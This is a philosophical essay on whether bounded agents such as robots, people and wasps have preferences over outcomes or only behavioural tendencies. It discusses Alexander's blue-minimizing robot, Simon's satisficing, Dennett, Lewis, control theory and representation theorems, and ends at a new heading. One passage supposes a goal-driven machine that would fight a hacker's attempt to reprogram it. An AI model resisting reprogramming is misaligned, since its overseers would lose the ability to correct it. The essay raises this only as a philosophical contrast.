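# Whether Bounded Agents Have Preferences over Outcomes or Only Tendencies

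## The question and a robot that illustrates it

Decision theory explains an agent's actions by its beliefs and preferences. The standard theory assumes that the agent knows all its options, assigns a probability to everything that might happen and immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows. People, animals, firms and machines are instead bounded agents. They have limited information, memory and computing time, and they act on a world model (an internal representation of how things are and what their actions lead to) that leaves out most of the world. They also often fail to bring about what they seem to be pursuing. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such agents still prefer some outcomes to others, or merely tend to behave in certain ways while observers attribute preferences to them.

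The disagreement is easier to see in a simple imaginary robot that Scott Alexander (2011) describes in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a LessWrong post he wrote under the name Yvain. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret, and it follows one short program. It drives forward a set distance, then sweeps the camera round while computing the average red, green and blue values of the image's pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area, and drives on.

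Anyone who watched the robot for a while would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue things, and would probably guess at a reason. Perhaps surgeons use it to burn away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a security agency sends it against terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which cannot read the robot's source code and has to learn about the robot by watching it. The module might well conclude, as the observer did, that its own purpose is to destroy blue things.

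Now suppose the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of the projector. When the camera passes over the projector, the robot doesn't fire, because the projector isn't blue. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires its laser, which passes straight through with no effect. The same thing happens on every visit. Shooting the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot never does this, even after someone has taught its side module exactly what a hologram projector is and how it works.

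If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, yellow things register as blue, so the robot shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. It does not resist the person fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and it does not correct for the lens afterwards, because its program contains no instruction to do either. The side module notices that something has gone wrong, and may be horrified, but the robot keeps shooting as before. Alexander concludes that the mistake was calling the machine a blue-minimizer in the first place.

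### A second robot, which plans

One reader of the post objected that the robot is a special case, because the consequences of its decisions have no influence on those decisions. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered by describing a robot that does look ahead but behaves the same way. This robot models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change the cell's colour. Its utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, gives a negative score to the existence of blue cells.

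In the projector room, this robot's camera picks up a patch of blue, and the robot marks a cell of its grid as blue. It compares its possible actions, predicts that shooting at that cell will change the cell's colour, gives that outcome the highest score, and fires. The projector is also on the grid, as a grey cell, but the model doesn't connect it with the blue cell in front of it, so the robot has no reason to shoot there. With the lens on, the robot marks yellow objects as blue cells, and the same reasoning leads it to the same wrong targets. Its visible behaviour would be the same as that of Alexander's robot.

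Wei Dai asks what this second robot "actually wants", given that the world is not really a grid of coloured cells. Other commenters proposed answers, including that it wants fewer blue cells in its own model and that the question need not bother anyone.

Each robot isolates a different problem. Alexander's robot does no planning and has no representation of what firing the laser leads to, so if it wants less blue in the world, that want must consist of something other than a forecast and a score. Wei Dai's robot has both, but its scores apply to arrangements of a grid, and it is unclear which arrangements of the actual world, if any, they refer to. Most bounded agents presumably have some of each problem. A person driving to work relies partly on habits that involve no forecast and partly on an inaccurate mental map of the town.

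### Acts, states and outcomes

To say what a preference over outcomes would be, one needs the vocabulary of the standard theory. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may not know. An outcome is a way things could turn out, described apart from the act that brings it about. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* the agent's beliefs take the form of credences, which are probabilities measuring how confident it is, and its goals take the form of utilities, numbers measuring how much it values each outcome. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

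EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose a third robot, an ideal one, enters the projector room. It really does care about ridding the world of blue, and a little about its battery. It gives 10 points to getting rid of the blue and takes off 1 point for the charge that a shot uses up. It does not know whether the blue patch is a solid object or a hologram thrown by the grey box, and it puts the chance of a hologram at 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and any similar ones would do.)

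| Act | Patch is solid (0.8) | Patch is a hologram (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the patch | Blue gone, battery lower: 9 | Blue remains, battery lower: −1 | 7 |
| Fire at the grey box | Blue remains, battery lower: −1 | Blue gone, battery lower: 9 | 1 |
| Drive on | Blue remains, battery full: 0 | Blue remains, battery full: 0 | 0 |

The ideal robot fires at the patch, like the other two. But if the laser passes through, and the robot raises its probability for the hologram to 0.95, firing at the patch is now worth −0.5 and firing at the box 8.5, so it fires at the box. Its utilities have not changed. "Blue gone, battery lower" appears in two rows of the table, as the result of two different acts, and the robot chooses whichever act it currently believes will lead to that outcome.

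From here on, a "preference over outcomes" means a ranking of ways things could turn out that, together with the agent's beliefs, explains what it does. A tendency is a disposition to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, without any such ranking to explain it. "Fires when the blue value passes the threshold" describes a tendency. An agent with preferences also has dispositions, so the dispute is over whether a ranking of outcomes explains them.

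### What a bounded agent lacks

The ideal robot had three acts, two states and a probability for each. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon spent much of his career studying agents that lack such a well-defined problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality". The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, defines it as the rationality of decision makers of limited abilities. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his circumstances, has stable, well-organised preferences, and can calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Simon proposed to replace him with an agent that has only the information and computing power that organisms actually have.

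Such an organism will not have a full list of outcomes. Simon points out that the classical picture leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, because it requires the chooser to specify exactly what each outcome would be and how good. The organism may not have a full list of acts either. Simon distinguishes the alternatives open to an organism from the usually smaller set it considers. In Schwarz's everyday examples, someone goes to the shop and forgets to buy the soap, or walks along the highway because the route through the park, which was better by their own standards, never came to mind.

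Bounded agents also lack exact probabilities. In the flat-hunting example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a perfect optimiser would need the chance that flat B will still be available if the offer on flat A falls through, and it is hard to see how anyone would work that out. Even an agent that had the probabilities would struggle to store them. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions, which he calls an absurdly small number. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without simplifying assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each.

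Bounded agents also have limited time to calculate. Schwarz offers £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, so a reasoner who satisfied the laws of probability would already be certain of it and would collect the money. The problem is worse in chess, where, by Simon's rough estimate, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player.

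An agent that does not calculate may still conform to the principle of maximising expected utility. As Schwarz stresses, the principle specifies which act to choose, not how the agent arrives at it. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning out of habit may be doing exactly what a full calculation would select. Simon claimed only that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the classical computations, and he conceded that the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind.

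### Satisficing

His alternative was a far less demanding procedure. The agent sets an aspiration level, which is a standard for what counts as good enough, then looks at the options as they come and takes the first one that meets it. Simon named this satisficing in a 1956 sequel. He illustrated it with a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each equally likely to be $13,000, $16,000 or $19,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. A satisficer who is offered $16,000 on the first day takes it.

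A seller who maximises would turn down $16,000 on the first day. On the last day she must accept whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average. On the second day she can hold out for $19,000 and expect $16,000 otherwise, so reaching that day with the house unsold is worth (19,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) / 3 = $17,000, more than the first-day offer. In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that the right acceptance price today is the expected price if the house does not sell today and the seller sets the later prices optimally. He notes that to use this rule, the seller needs practically complete information about the probabilities of offers on all the later days. A seller without it will start high, watch what people offer, and move the price up or down until someone meets it.

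Summaries of the theory tend to leave out this adjustment. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a standard that nobody can meet does not last forever. Critics have asked whether that is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that choosing a sensible threshold may be as hard as optimising. For example, a car buyer who sets the standard too low will take the first car on the lot.

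Simon's work can be read either way on whether a satisficer has preferences over outcomes. In the 1955 paper, the house seller does rank outcomes, but only coarsely, as satisfactory or unsatisfactory prices, and searches for an act that leads to a satisfactory one. Simon also remarks that a limited organism simplifies the world in order to choose, and that the gaps between its simplified model and reality explain much of what it does. Wei Dai's robot, with its flat grid, is an extreme case of such a gap.

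The 1956 paper leans the other way. Its question is how simple a choice mechanism could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. The model is a forager that looks for scarce resources and can see only a short way ahead. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer implementation, shows how much the forager's success depends on how far it can see and on moving fairly directly. The layout of the surroundings accounts for much of what one might credit to the chooser's mind. Marcin Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon acknowledged a likeness between his account and the robots built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, which were real machines and much closer to Alexander's robot than to economic man.

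### Two views and four questions

On one view, bounded agents have preferences over outcomes and try to satisfy them with poor information, crude world models and too little time. When an agent fails to get what it prefers, these limits explain the failure, but the agent still has the preference.

On the other view, bounded agents have only tendencies, which certain conditions trigger whether or not the result is good. Observers attribute preferences to these agents as a convenient summary of their behaviour, and an agent that observes itself may do the same.

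The two sides agree on most of the facts about both robots, and about the house seller. They part on four questions:

1. Can a preference concern a world that the agent misrepresents? Wei Dai's robot ranks arrangements of a grid that does not exist, and the human picture of the world is surely wrong in places as well.
2. Does the behaviour change when it stops serving the outcome? The ideal robot in the table turned its laser on the grey box once it had learned about the hologram. Alexander's robot went on firing at the patch.
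3. How much inconsistency can a preference survive? People often choose differently between the same two options when someone rewords them or adds another to the list, and a ranking that shifts with the wording may not be much of a ranking.
4. Can any evidence separate the two descriptions? The two robots behave identically, though only one of them plans, so it may be that no amount of watching would settle the matter and that one would have to look inside, or that looking inside would not settle it either.

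## The case that bounded agents have preferences over outcomes

Anyone who thinks that a bounded agent prefers one outcome to another has to explain what the preference consists in, since the agent often acts in ways that don't bring that outcome about. Philosophers, control engineers and decision theorists have given different explanations, some of which attribute much more to the agent than others do.

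### Interpretivism

Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs and preferences consists in being best explained as having them. For example, Karl wants a drink if the best explanation of what he does in his circumstances includes his wanting a drink. An interpretivist doesn't expect to find a preference as a separate item in the brain.

Karl comes from *Radical Interpretation* (1974), by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis supposes that we know everything about Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. Lewis asks how the physical facts settle the rest, and answers with a set of principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy. The rationalisation principle requires that the beliefs and desires we assign to Karl give him good reasons for his behaviour. The principle of charity requires that they be roughly the ones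 he ought to have, given the life he has led and the evidence he has seen.

Rationalisation alone would allow absurd interpretations. When Karl opens an umbrella in the rain, we could explain his action by saying that he wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas attract water. But Karl has seen what umbrellas do, so charity excludes that belief. Without it, a desire to get soaked wouldn't explain why he opened the umbrella, so we have no reason to attribute that desire to him.

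Charity also allows for error, because reasonable beliefs can be false when the evidence misleads. If Karl has never come across a hologram and sees one of a blue object, he ought to believe that something solid is there. Suppose he throws a stone at it. An interpreter can say that Karl wants the object gone and mistakenly believes it is solid. The false belief explains why he threw a stone at thin air, so his failure doesn't count against his having the preference.

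Daniel Dennett arrived at a similar view by thinking about prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the intentional stance, a method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably across a wide range of situations really does have beliefs and desires. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption on learning where the system falls short.

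Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle in a human body. A woman answers the telephone, and her half of the conversation makes clear that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only after an immense calculation, and he has no idea how the Earthling managed without one. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed something real about human beings.

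Dennett is willing to take the same stance towards a thermostat. He allows it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. But hardly anything in the device ties these to rooms or warmth, since the same mechanism with a different sensor and switch could keep a water tank full. If an engineer gives the thermostat more ways to sense and act on the room, it will work in fewer other settings, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about this room. Dennett sees no point in this process at which pretend preferences become real. Lewis's principles were meant for people, and an interpreter can do little with the principle of charity when a device has almost no history of evidence.

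The obvious objection to interpretivism is that a preference that exists only in an observer's explanation isn't something the agent has. One reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* wrote that Alexander's robot "is what it is and does what it does", whatever stories our brains make up to explain it. The reader thought this was true of every system, however complex. If so, interpretivism supports the view that bounded agents have only tendencies.

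Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows evenly spaced black squares, except that nine dots are the wrong colour, it can be described by a rule for the squares and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate any dot among 900, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits, and the rule takes a few dozen more. This description is far shorter than a list of every dot. If half the dots were wrong at random, listing the exceptions would take more bits than listing every dot, and the picture would no longer contain the pattern of squares.

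Whether a shorter description exists does not depend on whether anyone looks for it. The pattern also doesn't have to be exact, which matters for bounded agents. If someone occasionally takes a wrong turning on the way to work, the wrong turnings are like the nine bad dots, and "wants to get to work" still describes the person's behaviour far more briefly than a list of movements would.

I find this convincing as an answer to the charge of mere storytelling, but it won't satisfy someone who wants preferences to be definite states of an agent. On Dennett's account preferences come in degrees, and an agent whose behaviour has enough exceptions doesn't really have a preference. Quite different goals may also fit the same behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepts that in some such cases no further fact settles which goal the agent has.

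### Goals as controlled variables

Richard Kennaway, who commented at length on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, argues, without appealing to an interpreter, that the robot has a goal. He relies on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats and cruise controls. A control system senses a quantity (the controlled variable), compares it with a reference value, and acts to reduce the difference (the error). Kennaway holds that a goal is a controlled variable together with its reference value. In the robot's case, the variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error.

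Alexander had argued that the robot's program fully accounts for what it does, leaving nothing for a goal to explain. Kennaway answers that one might as well argue that the robot has no goal because it consists of atoms. Kennaway thinks that goals still exist after a mechanism explains them, just as rainbows still exist after physicists explain them by the bending of light in raindrops. Kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, are different, because nobody goes on believing in them once physicists explain the noises in a mine.

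His example of the thermostat shows why the surroundings matter. On a workbench, a thermostat is a plain stimulus-response device. An experimenter can set its sensor to any temperature and watch the switch open or close. On a wall it behaves differently, because the boiler it controls changes the temperature its sensor measures. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and opening a window would cool an unheated room to 12. With the thermostat working, the boiler runs for longer and the room stays close to 20. The boiler's output changes with the draught, so the temperature hardly changes.

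If someone puts a candle near the thermostat in that room, the thermostat turns the heating down and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who looked only for stimuli and responses, and didn't know about the thermostat, might conclude that candles cool rooms. Kennaway thinks that psychologists who study behaviour as responses to stimuli often make the same mistake about animals, which spend most of their time keeping things as they want them.

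Alexander replied that the robot's program and its supposed goal predict different behaviour in unusual cases, so the goal is not just another name for the program. He imagined a second machine that has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, it would do whatever it could to stop him, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-shooting robot would let anyone change its program. Alexander compared this to Newton's and Einstein's mechanics, which nobody would call the same theory even though they agree in most cases, because they differ in extreme ones.

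Kennaway did not think a goal has to involve so much. The robot keeps the number of blue objects at zero in the surroundings its designers had in mind. If someone brings in blue objects that a laser can't harm, the robot fails as any control system does when a disturbance is too strong for it, like a thermostat overwhelmed by a powerful heater. He added that the robot has no further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects, though its designers may well have that goal without having built it into the machine. Whether an overwhelmed control system is still a control system seemed to him a question about words, like whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

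Alexander then partly conceded the point. He wrote that if a goal is no more than that, then the robot has goals, and his claim should be that they are not "context-independent and reflective". This is much weaker than the claim in his original post that the robot isn't maximising or minimising anything. But he had also pointed out that nothing in the program keeps count of blue objects, and he later insisted that the robot, unlike the thermostat, is a stimulus-response device.

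It's also often unclear what a control system controls. In the candle example, the air at the sensor stays at the set temperature while the rest of the room cools. Strictly, then, the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and the room stays warm only as long as the two temperatures move together. The robot's goal is unclear in the same way. Kennaway had named the number of blue objects as what it minimises, but another commenter on Alexander's post suggested that a control theorist should take its goal to be minimising its perception of blue. Alexander answered that a robot with that goal would fire once, at its own camera. I think that expects too much of a simple control system, which has only one way of acting and can't look for a better one. But his answer does show that the control account doesn't by itself settle whether a goal concerns the world or the agent's own senses.

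People fit the account better than robots do, at least in principle. Kennaway draws on perceptual control theory, a psychological theory that describes a person as many layers of control systems, with the higher ones setting the reference values for the lower. A person drops a lower goal when it stops serving a higher one. That is much closer to a preference over outcomes than anything in a thermostat, because the person holds steady a result that many different acts could bring about.

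There is much less evidence for the theory at this level. Alexander said that every example he had found involved simple motor tasks such as controlling eye movements, and he could not see how to apply the theory convincingly to voting or taking heroin. Another commenter said he had seen no experimental evidence for it as an account of thinking. So the control argument gives a clear and fairly modest sense in which very simple systems have goals, but leaves open whether complicated human preferences are goals of the same kind.

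### Goals together with limits

It is easy to attribute a goal to an agent that reliably reaches it, but harder with a bounded agent, because a goal alone predicts its behaviour badly. In *Goal-directedness*, the mathematician Morgan Rogers takes up this problem and tries to say when pursuit of a goal best explains what an agent does.

Rogers describes two chess players, Deep Blue and Shallow Green. Shallow Green is much weaker and usually loses. If we assume that it pursues the goal of winning perfectly, we predict victories that don't happen. The goal of losing would predict the results better, but that explanation is implausible, so Rogers instead adds limits to the goal of winning. In this report, a goal-with-limits explanation combines a goal with stated limits on the agent's information, world model or reasoning.

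Shallow Green's reasoning is limited. It can examine only so many positions before each move, and it judges them crudely, perhaps by comparing the number of pieces on each side, whereas an ideal player would judge them by the chances of winning from there. An explanation that includes these limits predicts both that Shallow Green will lose to Deep Blue and how it will lose. Shallow Green will take a piece that its opponent leaves undefended and will avoid being checkmated on the next move, whereas a player who wanted to lose would do neither.

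Other limits concern the world model. Rogers imagines that Shallow Green has memorised a set of winning endgames and tracks its two knights as separate individuals, though the rules don't distinguish between them. If it reaches a memorised position with the other knight on the board, it doesn't recognise the position and may lose. It is still trying to win, but it treats the position as new, so from outside it looks careless about winning.

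An agent with a sound world model can also have too little information. Rogers's example is liar's dice, in which players hide their dice and make claims, true or false, about what everyone has rolled. A player may understand the game completely and still not know which of many possible situations she is in. She may also reason badly about the odds, for instance by thinking a rare roll is less likely because it has just come up.

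#### The wasp and the sugar trap

Rogers describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. Saying that the wasp wants sugar explains this reasonably well, but saying that it wants to be in the trap does better by the usual standards of accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity, since the trap is where it ends up. Rogers instead proposes that the wasp wants to take food back to its nest and overestimates its chance of leaving the trap with it.

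Suppose the sugar is worth 10 to the wasp if the wasp gets it home, and a nearby flower offers nectar worth 3 at no risk. Suppose also that the true chance of escaping the trap is 0.01, but in the wasp's world model it is 0.9.

| | Chance of getting home | Value of trying the trap | Value of the flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the wasp represents it | 0.9 | 9 | 3 |
| As it really is | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 |

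With these figures, a wasp that wanted sugar and understood traps would go to the flower. A wasp that wanted sugar but overrated its chance of escape would go into the trap, and so would a wasp that wanted to be there. We therefore can't tell by watching the capture which of the last two we have. We start by treating these two hypotheses as equally likely.

Now someone moves the sugar outside the trap, and another wasp from the same nest follows the sugar. The first hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

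1 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1 that these wasps want sugar. If another independent trial had the same result, the odds would rise to 81 to 1. One could also cut a large exit in the trap. Sugar-seeking wasps should then fly home with their load, and trap-seeking ones should stay. The limit in the first hypothesis explains the original failure, and we can still use the goal to predict the wasps' behavior where the limit no longer matters.

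Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They write down a model of an agent with certain preferences, certain beliefs and certain faults in its planning, and calculate how likely such an agent would be to make the choices they have observed. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each combination:

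P(preferences, beliefs, faults | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, beliefs, faults) × P(preferences, beliefs, faults)

The faults they consider include hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to rewards that are very close. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. In a simplified version, a reward of size R at a delay of t steps feels worth R / (1 + t). The doughnut is worth 6, the café meal is worth 10, and the café is two steps beyond the shop. Four steps before the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal 10/7, or about 1.4, so the person heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the meal only 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person goes in.

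This person's route makes sense if they preferred the café and gave in to temptation on the way. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the person likes doughnuts best, but a doughnut lover would have gone to the branch of the doughnut shop closer to where the person started. Evans and his colleagues also described such choices to human volunteers, whose explanations were much like the model's and cited false beliefs and lapses of this sort. This is evidence about how people attribute preferences, but it doesn't show that the attributions are correct, although it would be surprising if such a common practice had no record of success.

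#### Whether the limits do all the work

The main objection is that one can fit any goal to any behaviour by assuming enough limits on the agent. An explanation that uses goals and limits has four parts: a world model, a goal, a statement of what the agent knows and a description of how it reasons. Rogers takes the objection seriously and conjectures that one can make the explanation fit the behaviour perfectly by complicating any one part while keeping the other three as simple as possible. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has proved this for the goal, and an argument by another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, more or less establishes it for the reasoning. It is unproved for the world model and the agent's knowledge.

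Rogers's answer is to penalise complexity. The default at every stage is a perfectly rational agent with an accurate world model, which carries no penalty, and each departure from it adds one. Assuming that wasps overrate their chance of getting out of traps adds only a small penalty, and it explains every wasp in the trap. A goal built to fit one wasp's exact flight path would be as complicated as the path itself, so it would summarise nothing. This is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, with the agent's limits in place of the bad dots.

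The penalty for complexity addresses contrived explanations, but Rogers finds a problem that it doesn't remove. To predict an agent's behaviour accurately, one has to describe its planner, the procedure (good or bad) that turns a goal and beliefs into actions. The planner may be a rule of thumb that has little to do with the goal. A full enough description of what the agent does can then make the goal unnecessary for prediction. For example, "Shallow Green wants to win, but it always takes the most valuable piece it can" may predict its moves no better than "Shallow Green always takes the most valuable piece it can."

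Rogers doesn't claim to have solved this. Rogers proposes comparing whole classes of explanations instead of judging them one at a time, and expects the line between behaviour that pursues a goal and behaviour that doesn't to be very blurry. For many ordinary cases, I think a better reply is to change the situation and see how the agent behaves. If Shallow Green gives up a valuable piece to deliver checkmate, the rule about taking pieces is wrong and we have reason to attribute the goal of winning to it. If it never makes such a sacrifice, the rule may be a complete explanation of its play.

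### Utilities without ideal rationality

Decision theorists use representation theorems to argue more formally that an agent has the kind of beliefs and preferences found in the expected utility formula. A representation theorem is a proof that choices meeting stated conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, or a weaker version of it. Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in the 1920s, and the best-known later versions are by Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Their conditions fit only ideal agents, whose credences obey all the laws of probability and who recognise every logical truth.

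Edward Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, tries to prove something similar about real people. His subject's credences may violate the laws of probability. She may doubt an arithmetical truth, such as that 82,717 is 181 times 457. She may be more confident of one claim than of another that it entails, if she hasn't noticed the connection. She needn't have opinions about highly specific possibilities, and she may fail to maximise expected utility in most of her choices.

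Elliott can allow so much because his conditions apply to only a small part of her preferences. They cover a set of outcomes, together with simple gambles that give one outcome if some proposition is true and another if it is false. Within this set, the theorem yields a credence for each proposition and a utility for each outcome, such that she ranks the outcomes by their utilities and the gambles by this formula:

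U(o₁ if P, otherwise o₂) = Cr(P) × U(o₁) + Cr(not P) × U(o₂)

Here Cr(P) is her credence in P. The credences are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Her credences in a proposition and its negation still add up to 1, but almost none of the other usual laws of probability remain.

The proof follows a method of Ramsey's. Suppose Ann would rather go to a concert than to a film, and would rather go to a film than stay at home. Elliott first needs a proposition that Ann considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose a coin will be tossed, and Ann doesn't care whether she gets the concert on heads and stays home on tails, or the other way round. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first gamble, and if she thought tails more likely, she would prefer the second, so her credence in heads must be ½.

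We can now use the coin to measure utilities. Suppose Ann is indifferent between the film for certain and a coin toss between the concert and home. The film's utility must then be halfway between those of the concert and home. If home has utility 0 and the concert 100, the film has 50. A coin toss between the concert and the film then has utility 75.

With utilities in place, her other credences follow. Offer Ann the concert if it rains tomorrow and home if it doesn't, and suppose she values this exactly as much as the coin toss worth 75. Her credence in rain is the distance of the gamble's value from the worse outcome, as a share of the distance between the two outcomes:

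Cr(rain) = (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75

For this to make sense, she must give the same answer whatever the prizes are. If the prizes were the concert and the film, the gamble on rain would have to be worth 87.5, three quarters of the way from 50 to 100. One of Elliott's axioms requires this. (His actual outcomes are slightly more detailed than Ann's, since each must include the result of the gamble, such as "the concert, and it rains".)

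Some of the other conditions are also demanding. Within the chosen set, Ann's preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers the concert to the film and the film to home, she prefers the concert to home. They must also be complete, which means that for any two outcomes or gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Elliott calls completeness a strong requirement and doubts that many ordinary people meet it. He also assumes that Ann neither seeks nor avoids risk in these gambles, and that she never takes something possible to be impossible. The theorem therefore relaxes the demands on an agent's beliefs much more than the demands on this part of its preferences.

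#### Representation and reality

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raise an objection to the earlier theorems that would apply even to a perfect one: "Representation is one thing, reality is another." One can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Similarly, a proof that someone's preferences fit a set of utilities doesn't show that those utilities describe her state of mind.

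They reinforce the point with an example about Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility and his preferences satisfy a theorem's conditions. If his credences and utilities were replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stayed the same, the theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities, which would now be wrong. The theorem therefore shows only that his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, who may not be Holmes himself.

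A defender could add a premise to close this gap, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that the premise will be either unjustified or uninteresting. If it is the empirical claim that people maximise expected utility, plenty of evidence contradicts it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but won't make the same trip to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. People on diets eat things they know they will regret. The defender could reply that the dieter's utilities changed when the cake appeared. But if every impulse and habit counts as part of utility, then utility is just whatever remains of preference after subtracting belief, and the claim that people maximise it is uninteresting.

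An interpretivist can easily reply that a tireless teller would do many things the bank machine doesn't, such as answer a question about the weather, so the teller hypothesis is far from the best explanation of the machine's behaviour. The Holmes case is harder because, by stipulation, his preferences stay the same throughout. Lewis would presumably appeal to the principle of charity, which requires Holmes's beliefs to fit the evidence he has seen as well as the choices he makes.

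Elliott largely accepts this. He says that credences can't depend on preferences alone, because they also respond to perception and reasoning, and he cites Lewis on the need for charity. He also agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that drawing conclusions about a real person from a theorem requires further premises. She must satisfy the theorem's conditions, actually form her preferences by its rule, and have credences and utilities of the general form it gives them. Holmes with Moriarty's utilities violates the second premise, so the argument doesn't apply to him. Elliott weakens the conditions to make such premises believable for ordinary people, but he concedes that no existing theorem achieves this.

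He allows some idealisation of the circumstances. We may ask what someone would prefer if she were sober, unstressed and not pressed for time, as long as the change wouldn't significantly alter her credences and utilities. This condition is a real restriction for a bounded agent, because it is always short of time. If its utilities shifted whenever it had longer to think, the idealised utilities would not be its own.

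Elliott's theorem supports a claim about agents who already have preferences. Those preferences have definite strengths even if the agents' beliefs are confused and incomplete, provided that a suitable part of the preferences is orderly. Elliott assumes that ordinary people have preferences, which he regards as mental states that underlie their choices and their dispositions to choose. Someone who thinks that there are only dispositions will reject that assumption, which the axioms presuppose.

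## The case that bounded agents have only tendencies

Elliott's theorem assumes a person who already has preferences, whereas proponents of the opposing view start with an agent that seems to have none and ask how much people differ from it.

### Patching the robot's goal

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander claims that the robot isn't maximising or minimising anything. He knows that we can always rescue the goal by qualifying it. After the projector room, we could say that the robot minimises blue except where holograms are involved, and after the lens, that it minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, with the same exception for holograms. Alexander likens this to overfitting a curve. An overfitted curve is so flexible that it runs through every data point, errors included, and it usually misses the next point. Similarly, a goal adjusted to fit every past failure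 doesn't help us predict what the robot will do next.

Some of his readers ran into this trouble when they tried to state the robot's goal. One proposed that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another pointed out that if someone put a blue-tinted mirror in front of the robot, it would shoot itself, which would greatly reduce its future shooting. A defender answered that a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either, so the preference might survive. But if the camera were indestructible and the gun weren't, the robot would still fire at the mirror, and would then go on seeing blue without being able to shoot. Perhaps it only wants to try to shoot, but it would do nothing to protect the part of its program that makes it try. By the end, one reader was inclined to agree that goals don't describe the robot's behaviour.

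"It fires at whatever registers as blue" predicts what happens with the projector, the lens, the mirror and the fragile gun without amendment. The tendency is therefore the better explanation by the standards that Dennett and Rogers use to defend goals, since its description is shorter and has no exceptions. One could reply that the robot has a goal with limits, in that it wants less blue but takes every blue patch for a solid object and never learns otherwise. That explanation predicts the same shots, but its predictions now come entirely from the limits. We could delete the goal and still make the same predictions, which is the problem that Rogers left unsolved.

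Alexander attributes the real goal in the story to the designers. If the US Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, then the department had a goal, which became what Alexander calls a "lost purpose" once the programmers had turned it into code. One reader added that we may still speak of the robot's goal in a derived sense, because the robot and its designers work towards the same end, though only the designers intend it. We call a diet healthy in a similar way, because of what it does for the person who eats it.

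### From the robot to people

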